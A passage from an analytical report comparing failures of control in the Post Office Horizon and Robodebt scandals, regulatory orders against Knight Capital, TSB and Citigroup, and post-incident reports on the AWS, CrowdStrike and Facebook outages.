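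Fraser rejected Worden's assumption about frequency, because several bugs needed a particular combination of events and so appeared only occasionally. One of them, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could count money twice when a subpostmaster moved it from one till to another. Subpostmasters there reported it in 2005, but it had probably been in Horizon since 2000. In February 2006 a Fujitsu engineer wrote that the underlying problem had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser found that its effects lasted until 2010, and as far as he could tell nobody had warned the subpostmasters.

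Another bug began in July 2011, when the rules for archiving old data changed. Some records from the end of 2010 stayed in a table that Horizon used to produce branch statements, and Horizon used them again when the same trading period came round a year later. The fault affected 14 branches and lasted until 2013. Worden blamed the delay in fixing it on a breakdown in communication between the Post Office and Fujitsu. The fault also appeared only once a year, which gave people few chances to spot a pattern.

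The fault records are the strongest evidence in the case, because engineers wrote them at the time and for their own use. They show that particular bugs existed and when someone noticed them, but not how many faults went unreported.

### The first volume of the inquiry's report

A court could decide whether Horizon had bugs, but it was mainly left to the public inquiry to find out who in the Post Office knew about them. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025, Volume 1) concluded that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon went into branches that it could show false gains and losses. It also found that some senior and junior Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original version could make errors. The Post Office nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post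 Office wrongly held thousands more responsible for losses.

That finding covers both managers who knew and managers who only should have known. In the first case, the organisation had the information and some of its people concealed or ignored it. In the second, the organisation was unable to learn what its own system was doing, which is a loss of control in the sense used here. Williams has left his evidence on this point to later volumes, so readers cannot yet tell how many managers fall into each group.

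Volume 1 deals mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and with compensation. By 31 July 2026 the government had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants, including £1,026 million through the main scheme for people who had covered false shortfalls (UK government, *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*, 2026). Two months later the total had reached about £1,731 million for more than 14,000 people, and officials had settled 87% of the claims received (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, October 2026).

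No later volume had appeared by the end of November 2026. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said that five more volumes would come out together and were still some months away. He had originally allowed about a year for them, but analysing the documents took longer than he expected, and he had not yet sent all the warning letters.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It began with a pilot in 2015. The benefit a person could receive depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed a total for a longer period, often a whole year. Officials divided that total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

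Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. She earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights of work. Averaging that over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she earned nothing. She correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the calculation makes it look as if she hid A$13,000.

Suppose a simplified rule in which the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings has no effect, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. Earnings of A$1,000 would then reduce the benefit by (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450, so over 13 fortnights she would appear to owe A$5,850. The table compares her with two people who also earned A$26,000 in the year and claimed for 13 fortnights, but hid their earnings from the department.

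| Person | Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked half the year, claimed in the other half | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Worked steadily all year | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Worked half the year, claimed in those same months | A$2,000 | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives the right result for the steady worker, but it produces a debt that the honest claimant does not owe and misses A$650 that the third person owes. The annual total is the same for all three, so no calculation based on it alone can tell them apart. The department needed evidence of each person's earnings in each fortnight, such as payslips, which for the earliest debts were already several years old.

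Holmes had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable methodology" had become government policy. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that the scheme had failed the public in many other ways.

### Advice and warnings

Officials had heard the main legal objection to the scheme before it began. According to the magazine LSJ's account of Holmes's report, the Department of Human Services set out the idea in an internal minute in June 2014 without mentioning any legal obstacle. That October it told the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. Social Services sought its own legal advice, and in November its lawyers replied that averaging "did not accord with legislation". Holmes found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

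Holmes also found "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light". Without that finding, the gap would resemble the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan found at NASA.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, recounts that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 and that ministers and officials persisted with it for three more years. People who appealed to a tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to numerous decisions against averaging while the scheme was running. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept averaging other people's incomes.

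The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in 2017. The acting ombudsman left concerns about its legality out of his report, and Holmes concluded that the omission had given Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. That September, while people were openly questioning whether averaging was lawful, the legal team at Social Services sought advice that would justify it. Neilson (2023) describes this in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* as one of the most significant failures that Holmes identified among the departments' own lawyers.

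In November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes Holmes's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The government had already settled a class action in 2020 for A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

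### Two different failures

Horizon fits the definition of lost control fairly well. The Post Office believed, or at least insisted, that its accounts were right, so when a branch came up short, it concluded that the subpostmaster had taken money or made a mistake. A new bug could therefore make more subpostmasters look like thieves without making the Post Office doubt the software. Subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived, but their complaints could not correct the Post Office's view because it already suspected them.

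Robodebt was not out of control in that way. The software did the division that officials had chosen, and they could read the formula. They could have stopped the scheme at any time, as they eventually did. Better testing would not have found a bug. The officials lacked a lawful and accurate basis for the debts, and people had told them so.

Control does seem to have failed higher up Nancy Leveson's hierarchy, between the legislators and the officials. Australia's parliament had set the rules for calculating benefits, and the department broke them for years without effective correction. But this was a loss of control over a department, and repairing the department's computers would not have fixed it.

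The two cases differ in degree. People also rejected warnings about Horizon, and if Williams's later volumes establish that senior managers knew of the bugs and hid them, the Post Office will look more like the Australian departments. But even an honest Post Office would have needed better ways to find out when Horizon was wrong. The system's age or size is not much of an excuse. Worden himself thought it was probably no more complex than a large bank's computer systems and had less of the old software that "nobody dares touch".

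### Late, and only after failure

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999, and Volume 1 appeared nearly 26 years later. For Robodebt, eight years passed between the pilot and Holmes's report. Investigations of individuals take longer still. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, more than six years after officials stopped relying on averaging. In Britain, Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that the police have 135 people and say they need 210 to finish their case files by late 2027 or early 2028.

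Delay also damages the evidence. In June 2013, Post Office staff tried to reconstruct the history of the mismatch bug, which was less than three years old. They could no longer open the full log and relied partly on old personal emails. Witnesses also forget events or remember them in ways that suit them. Williams found many of his witnesses very reluctant to accept what senior staff had known.

Ministers order inquiries after scandals, so the organisations that inquiries examine are not typical. Holmes showed that lawyers had warned in 2014 against averaging. To judge how much that warning should have worried an official at the time, we would also need to know about the legal warnings that were mistaken, or that officials heeded without fuss, and no commission collects those. People who know the outcome also tend to overrate how clear the warnings were, an effect called hindsight bias that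 psychologists have measured in experiments.

For the same reason, neither inquiry can show how many other government systems have similar faults. Audits are better suited to that question. Even closely related software can be overlooked. Before Horizon, some branches kept their accounts on a program called Capture, which was probably faulty too. The British government has paid more than £9 million in redress to people affected by Capture, but it did not announce an independent investigation into the other pre-Horizon branch software until October 2026.

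## Regulators' findings against financial firms

Financial regulators ask whether a firm had the controls that a written rule required, which is a narrower question than the Horizon and Robodebt inquiries asked. They publish their findings in an enforcement order, which sets out the controls the firm had, those it lacked, the rule it broke and what it must pay. If the firm fights the case, the regulator has to prove these facts to a court or tribunal. If the firm settles, they are facts that the regulator found and the firm agreed not to contest. Knight Capital, TSB and Citigroup, the three firms with the most instructive orders, all settled.

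A firm can breach a rule on controls without losing money, and a large loss does not in itself breach one. A regulator's order depends less on hindsight than an inquiry's criticisms do, because the rule existed before the failure. But many rules require only that controls be "reasonably designed", and officials decide what was reasonable after they have seen what went wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

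In 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August its software made billions of dollars' worth of unwanted share trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed that morning's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The fault was in a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. Until 2003 Knight used a router function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. Knight left the code on its servers after it stopped using the function. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was filled and stop.

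In July 2012 Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote code to replace a function called Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a setting on an order that tells the router which function to run. This was safe only if Power Peg was removed from all eight servers, but a technician copied the new code to only seven. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

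From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but that information never reached the router.

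The router kept trading while staff searched for the cause. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is often sensible, but the engineers had misunderstood the system. Orders were still arriving with the reused flag, so those seven servers began to run Power Peg as well.

In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling over 397 million shares. When the orders stopped, it owned about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

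The unwanted trades landed in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average rate, they broke that limit in less than a second. If breaking the limit counts as serious harm, no human could have acted in time, and only an automatic block would have worked. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The screen staff used to monitor the firm's positions did not show the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy.

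Suppose we apply the inequality with a more generous threshold, so that serious harm began at a loss of $100 million, about ten minutes in at the average rate. Detection was quick, because senior staff noticed the positions piling up when the market opened. Deciding what to do and stopping the system took most of the 45 minutes, and the SEC found that Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. But the trouble had first appeared in emails at 8:01. If someone had read them, a team that took the same 45 minutes would have finished well before the market opened.

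Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC's press release describes as its first case under the market access rule (SEC 2013). The stronger finding is that Knight had no firm-wide control to block orders automatically once they passed a pre-set limit on the firm's capital. The rule already required brokers to have one, so this finding does not depend on hindsight. The SEC also wrote that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the whole event, which is true but much easier to see afterwards.

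Knight had some warning that its checks were weak. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that desk's system but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. In its compliance reviews, Knight mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if the router failed.

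Nancy Leveson's approach seems to fit the Knight case better than Charles Perrow's idea of normal accidents. The case resembles a normal accident because it involved many small faults in a row, but a single constraint, that the router should not send out more shares than customers had ordered, would have contained them all. Knight had no control that compared the two amounts.

### TSB's migration

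Knight lost control in minutes through a mistake nobody noticed, while the British bank TSB lost it over a weekend, after more than two years of preparation and a board vote.

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a new version of Sabadell's own platform, which its subsidiary SABIS would build and run. Two regulators later investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks' soundness.

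TSB planned backwards from a target date in November 2017. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), the bank later admitted that it had chosen the date on "very little information". When the project ran late, TSB publicly announced a new date almost a month before its board approved the new plan. Testing then fell behind, and tests meant to run in sequence ran at the same time.

The new platform had two data centres working together, so that one could carry on if the other failed. In the weeks before the move, SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB's technology staff agreed informally, without recording the decision. They had considered the risk that testing both might disrupt live services, but not the risk of testing only one. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) concludes that testing both would probably have exposed the faulty configuration that later kept customers out of their accounts.

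With less testing to rely on, TSB depended more on its suppliers' assurances. On 5 April 2018 SABIS said in a letter that it was confident the platform was ready. It cited confirmations from three of its four critical suppliers, and the fourth followed before the move. All but one of the confirmations listed unfinished work, and the FCA called them partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation". The board never saw the letter. On 18 April it considered a 972-page memo in which the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, stated in one paragraph that the bank could rely on SABIS's confirmation.

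TSB moved most of the bank at once over the weekend of 20–22 April. The customers' data arrived intact, but the services did not work properly. On the Monday, only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded, and 59% of payments attempted there failed. About three-quarters of the planned telephone line capacity was missing. Callers who reached the automated menu waited around 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. The BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* reports that up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some for several weeks. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. By the following April it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress.

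TSB could have postponed the move again before that weekend, as it had already done. Afterwards it could not return to Lloyds's systems and could only wait for SABIS to repair the new ones. Moving customers in groups would have left it more options. Computer Weekly quotes an account of another bank's migration with IBM, in which the bank rehearsed and reversed the move several times, then opened the new system to staff, then to selected customers, and finally to everyone. TSB had moved some services early, including cash machines and card payments, and had run a pilot with staff, but these involved fewer suppliers and were technically simpler than what moved in April.

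TSB had also underestimated how long a repair might take. It judged that losing SABIS's services for more than 24 hours would seriously affect the business. Yet its crisis exercises assumed that staff would resolve any incident within a few days, and its instructions covered only the first 48 hours. Online and mobile banking stayed almost unusable until the Thursday.

TSB's board commissioned an independent review from the law firm Slaughter and May, which concluded in 2019 that neither the platform nor SABIS had been ready. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* quotes the review's view that the directors failed to put "certain additional common sense challenges" to the executives. ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* (2019) highlights its criticism of migrating in a single step.

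The board rejected parts of the review. TSB (2019) replied that nothing in nine successful rehearsals and early transitions, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, or written and oral assurances had suggested such disruption. This is probably an honest account of what the directors read, but they mistook a large volume of reassurance for a test of the system. The bank also told the FCA that it would not have gone ahead if it had thought an incident on this scale was possible, which shows that it was surprised but not that it had good reason to be.

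TSB paid the two regulators £48.65 million in penalties, which the Bank of England said would have been £69.5 million without a discount for settling. The PRA then fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600, for relying too heavily on SABIS's confirmation (*Final Notice*, 2023). He was personally accountable for the relationship with SABIS, and the PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to supervise it.

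### Citigroup's partial loss of control

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed that value into the box for the number of units, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). This created a $444 billion sell order covering 349 European stocks, and the firm's controls caught some of it.

A pop-up box showed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all at once. Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, stopped part of the basket. The trader then clicked "OK" in a second box to confirm the rest, about $196 billion. The table shows what happened to the money next, in billions of dollars.

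| Stage | Stopped or sold | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | – | 444 |
| Hard blocks at order entry | 248 stopped | 196 |
| Blocks on entry to the trading system | 7 stopped | 189 |
| Suspensions during selling | 163 stopped | about 26 |
| Sales before the trader cancelled | 1.4 sold | about 25 |

Citigroup also had time to catch the error because the trading algorithm was spreading the sale over the whole day. The trader noticed the error after 14 minutes and cancelled the rest of the sale. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

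The firm's controls and the trader's cancellation together kept more than 99% of the order off the market. But Citigroup still sold about 24 times what the trader had intended, so that percentage reflects the size of the error more than the quality of the controls. The staff responsible for spotting such errors did not help. One team was covering for absent colleagues and did not pass on 284 alerts. Another used software that filtered out nearly all of the suspension alerts, and emailed a warning about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

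Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control exists at several levels and can be lost at a lower level without being lost higher up. Citigroup lost control of one order for 14 minutes but kept control of its trading as a whole. Knight's loss of control spread to higher levels because the trades left the whole firm short of capital, and within a year Knight had merged with another company.

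Citigroup could still have easily prevented the failure. Its New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the same block in London would have stopped the whole order. London had a hard limit of $2 billion per stock, but the $444 billion was spread over 349 stocks, so the average order for a single stock was about $1.3 billion and passed under the limit. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million.

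The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) lists earlier signs of the kind Barry Turner would have looked for. In May 2018 a mishandled order cost Citigroup $2.7 million, and the firm's review found that the monitoring software did not rank alerts by size. A month later internal auditors could give only "limited assurance" about the controls on electronic trading. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls, although it acknowledges that Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had raised. Citigroup tested each system separately but never tested how an order would flow through all of them. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

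### What the rules now require

Rule 15c3-5, which Knight broke, remains the main American standard. A broker with direct access to an exchange must automatically block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Many brokers now have limits but set them badly. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports its recent examination findings in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), and FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* picks out firms that chose unreasonable thresholds and did not document their reasons. The exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities over controls that were too weak from November 2021 to April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*.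 FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, apparently about the same case, adds that the firm had no system for reviewing the soft blocks its traders overrode. Citigroup's London desk had much the same weaknesses. A regulator can easily check that a limit exists, but it has to understand the business to judge whether $2 billion is too high.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals more directly with problems like TSB's. It has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. They must test their systems regularly, report major incidents to regulators and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For important services, the contract must let the firm inspect the supplier, and the firm must have a plan for leaving that supplier. European authorities can also oversee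 the most critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named the first group, which includes the European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

British regulators start with the services customers receive. Under a framework introduced in 2021, a firm must identify its important business services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption it could allow before the harm became intolerable. Since the end of March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. An impact tolerance is close to a time to harm that the firm sets in advance, so a supervisor can compare it with the time the firm needs to recover.

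The value of the comparison depends on the scenario. TSB already had a figure of 24 hours, but many of its problems took weeks to solve, and it had not prepared for that. A tolerance set in hours or days would also have done little for Knight, which needed a limit that worked within seconds.

### The limits of settled orders

Knight accepted its order "without admitting or denying the findings". For decades the SEC also refused to settle unless a firm promised not to deny the allegations in public. Goodwin's *SEC Ends Long-Standing No-Admit/No-Deny Policy* (2026) explains that this policy was meant to avoid any impression that the SEC had punished conduct that never happened. Because of the promise, Knight's silence after 2013 is not evidence that it agreed with the findings.

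In May 2026, the SEC stopped requiring settling firms not to deny its allegations (Newsfile, *SEC Rescinds Policy Regarding Denials of Settlements in Enforcement Actions*, 2026). According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Formally Rescinds ‘No Deny’ Settlement Policy* (2026), firms can still settle without admitting anything, and the SEC will not enforce earlier no-deny promises. If firms use this freedom, readers will be able to compare a firm's account of a failure with the SEC's.

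British firms have a different reason to accept regulators' findings. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings, according to FCA (2024), and settling with both regulators saved it about £26 million. A firm might accept a doubtful finding to save that much. Settlement may also soften the wording. The notices on TSB state that certain matters "do not appear" to have reached the board, and acknowledge that the bank always intended to wait until it was ready. An outsider cannot tell whether such wording came from the evidence or the negotiation. The safest facts about TSB are those that the regulators and the bank all accept. They agree that its two data centres had inconsistent configurations and that the tests did not reveal this.

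A firm is not proven innocent of a claim just because an order omits it. In December 2025 a US court approved a settlement between the SEC and the trading firm Virtu over Virtu's policies and procedures. The SEC dropped its negligence-based fraud claims as part of the deal, even though the judge had earlier refused to dismiss them, according to National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025).

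Regulators also write orders about very few firms, and often only after a visible failure. The SEC adopted the market access rule in 2010 and first enforced it after Knight had lost $460 million. The Citigroup case was the PRA's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on it. The PRA penalised weaknesses that went back to 2018. It is unknown how many other brokers had old code on their servers and nobody to check an installation. To use invented numbers, if a technician misses a server once in every 100 installations and a broker makes 20 installations a year, the chance of a year without a mistake is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Out of 100 such brokers, all with Knight's weakness, about 82 would get through the year without even missing a server.

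## Technology firms' reports on their own outages

Regulators took more than four years to publish their findings on TSB's failed migration. Technology firms often publish a post-incident report within days of a failure, explaining what went wrong, why it happened and what they have repaired. Facebook published one the day after its outage of 4 October 2021. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had published a summary of its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 by 23 October, when the programmer Simon Willison quoted it. The security firm CrowdStrike published a preliminary review five days after its failure of 19 July 2024, and the full analysis 13 days later.

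Engineers supply most of the content of these reports, so readers can often learn which program overwrote which record, and at what minute, but almost never who approved the design, what a safer one would have cost, or whether staff had asked for one. Some of these omissions are deliberate. Many software engineers think that a review should not blame individuals, and Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who writes about outages, shows why in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*. After many emergency calls failed on the Australian telephone network Optus in September 2025, an independent reviewer listed ten mistakes by engineers and blamed a "lack of care". Hochstein objects that the engineer who did the upgrade had followed the chosen procedure exactly, and that three colleagues had checked it. The reviewer never found out why the procedure had looked reasonable to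 them.

### The empty address record at AWS

The AWS outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Those machines change constantly, so AWS updates the DNS records automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, install the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that if one fails, the others can continue. Before installing a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use.

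AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes how this arrangement failed just before midnight, Pacific time.

1. One Enactor ran into unusual delays and kept retrying. It had already checked its plan, but the Planner was meanwhile issuing many newer ones.
2. A faster Enactor installed the newest plan everywhere, then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own.
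3. At that moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia and installed its old plan over the new one.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in use, and so left the address record empty.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The slow Enactor's information was correct when it checked but out of date when it acted. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so a person had to repair them.

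DynamoDB's address disappeared from DNS at 11:48 pm. Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 am, and by 1:15 they had a temporary fix that got some of their internal tools working again. They restored the records at 2:25, two hours and 37 minutes after the failure. The outage continued for almost 12 more hours because other systems had fallen behind while DynamoDB was unreachable.

EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, was the worst affected. Its management software holds a lease on each physical server and must keep renewing it, using DynamoDB. During the outage the leases gradually lapsed, and when DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them all at once. This led to what AWS calls "congestive collapse", in which renewals timed out before the software could finish them and went back into the queue.

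A hypothetical office shows why such a queue does not clear by itself. Its staff process 100 forms an hour, and a form becomes void two hours after someone signs it. If 1,000 people sign at once, staff process 200 valid forms in the first two hours, and the rest are void by the time they reach the desk. Each person with a void form signs a new one and joins the back of an eight-hour queue, so that form will be void too, and the staff keep working without processing any more valid forms.

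AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 am, after several failed attempts, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28. A backlog of network settings then left new virtual machines without working connections. Automatic health checks wrongly treated the missing connections as faults and repeatedly took healthy equipment out of service, until engineers switched off part of the automation at 9:36. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 pm, although it was still repairing some customers' data warehouses at 4 am the next day.

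Craig Howard of AWS later discussed the outage in a public talk, which Surfing Complexity (2025) calls the firm's most insightful account of a failure so far. According to Surfing Complexity, Howard said that so many alarms went off that staff needed 15 minutes to find the one that identified the problem. After the outage, engineers built a mathematical model of the update system and found that the race condition was not in the original design. Later changes had introduced it, so even a perfect check of the original design would have missed it.

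Hochstein points out that the spare Enactors and the clean-up were there to make the service more reliable, which is close to Charles Perrow's complaint that safety devices add new ways for faults to combine. The management software and its expiring leases were also tightly coupled. But customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them, and AWS was able to switch off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed them.

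### CrowdStrike's missing input

CrowdStrike's program Falcon watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. To keep up with attackers, CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe suspicious behaviour and contain settings, not code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February 2024 the firm added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. This caused no crashes for months because every file that used the template had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st position. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a file that required a particular value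 there. When Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had tested the template several times. But all 12 of its automated test cases used the wildcard, and the program that checks each file before release expected 21 inputs because it relied on the same faulty definition. More checks of this kind would not have helped, because they would have shared the same false assumption. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) adds that the firm also relied on four earlier successful releases. Those releases showed only that files with a wildcard were safe.

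CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. The damage was far greater than that percentage suggests because large organisations use CrowdStrike. ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* lists grounded flights, interrupted television broadcasts, and disruption at banks, hospitals and shops.

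CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither precaution applied to the small files. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and waited 78 minutes, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers.

According to the root cause analysis, CrowdStrike has since added release stages and checks for these files, and has given customers more control over when and where the files arrive. The analysis does not explain why the firm had not done this before. The likely reason is that the files are meant to counter new attacks quickly, and every stage delays protection for some customers. That may have been a defensible choice, but judging it would require knowing how often a delay of a few hours lets an attacker in.

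Withdrawing the file kept it from reaching more machines but did not repair those that already had it, and CrowdStrike could not repair many of them remotely. Falcon starts early when Windows starts, so a machine could crash again before it downloaded the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to restart each machine to give it a chance to download that version. If it crashed again, somebody had to start it in a restricted mode, find the file and delete it by hand, and an encrypted machine might also require a recovery key. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July.

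### Facebook's lost tools

When Facebook's service went down in 2021, its engineers also lost the means to repair it. Facebook (2021) explains that during routine maintenance someone issued a command meant to measure the capacity of the backbone, the private network that joins the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An audit program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

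Facebook's DNS servers, which other computers use to find its services, automatically stop announcing their own addresses to the internet if they cannot reach the data centres. This is sensible when one location has a bad connection, but with the backbone down, the servers at every location did it at once. Nobody outside could find Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, although the DNS servers still worked.

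Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network or the separate emergency network, and without DNS many of their diagnostic tools failed. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, which it had made hard to enter, and the equipment inside was hard to alter even in person. For some hours Facebook could not monitor its systems well or fix them, because both tasks depended on the network that had failed.

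The last stage went better, although switching everything on at once could have caused a dangerous surge in electricity use. Staff had practised restarts in drills that took whole regions offline, but they had never practised losing the backbone.

Facebook's vice-president for infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, wrote that strong security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. In Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, the security researcher Fred Cohen argues that no single action should have such consequences and calls the company negligent. Cohen is probably right about the design, because one audit program was weak protection for an entire network. The charge of negligence depends on what Facebook knew about the weakness, and when the magazine asked about the audit program, a spokesman had "nothing further to share".

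### What the three failures have in common

In each case, undoing the original fault did not end the harm.

| Outage | Time to undo the original fault | Time to recover | What slowed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 14.5 hours | Overloaded systems, one with no recovery procedure |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | 10 days for about 99% of machines | Repairs by hand, often one machine at a time |
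| Facebook, 2021 | Not published | Until that evening | Staff had to go to the data centres and get in |

A firm that judges its control by how fast it can reverse a mistake, the second column, will therefore overrate itself.

David Woods, who studies how organisations cope with breakdowns (resilience engineering), uses the AWS outage as a benchmark. His December 2025 slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), describe "wide swath outages", in which one breakdown in one organisation causes further failures at many others that seem unrelated to it but share a supplier. The AWS failure disrupted Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit, among other services (CU Boulder, 2025), and a customer of all four would have had no reason to expect them to fail together.

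Woods also revives a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it does what would be right in a different situation. This describes the slow Enactor, CrowdStrike's file checker and Facebook's DNS servers well. Woods also cites a study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that automatic protections against failure can themselves fail and make the crew's job harder. The AWS health checks did much the same. However, the study included only cases that had already gone wrong.

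Another shared feature is the circular dependency, in which people need a system to repair that same system. Facebook's case was the most severe. AWS had a milder one, because its engineers had to restore some internal tools before they could get much further. AWS customers also could not open support requests until 2:40 am.

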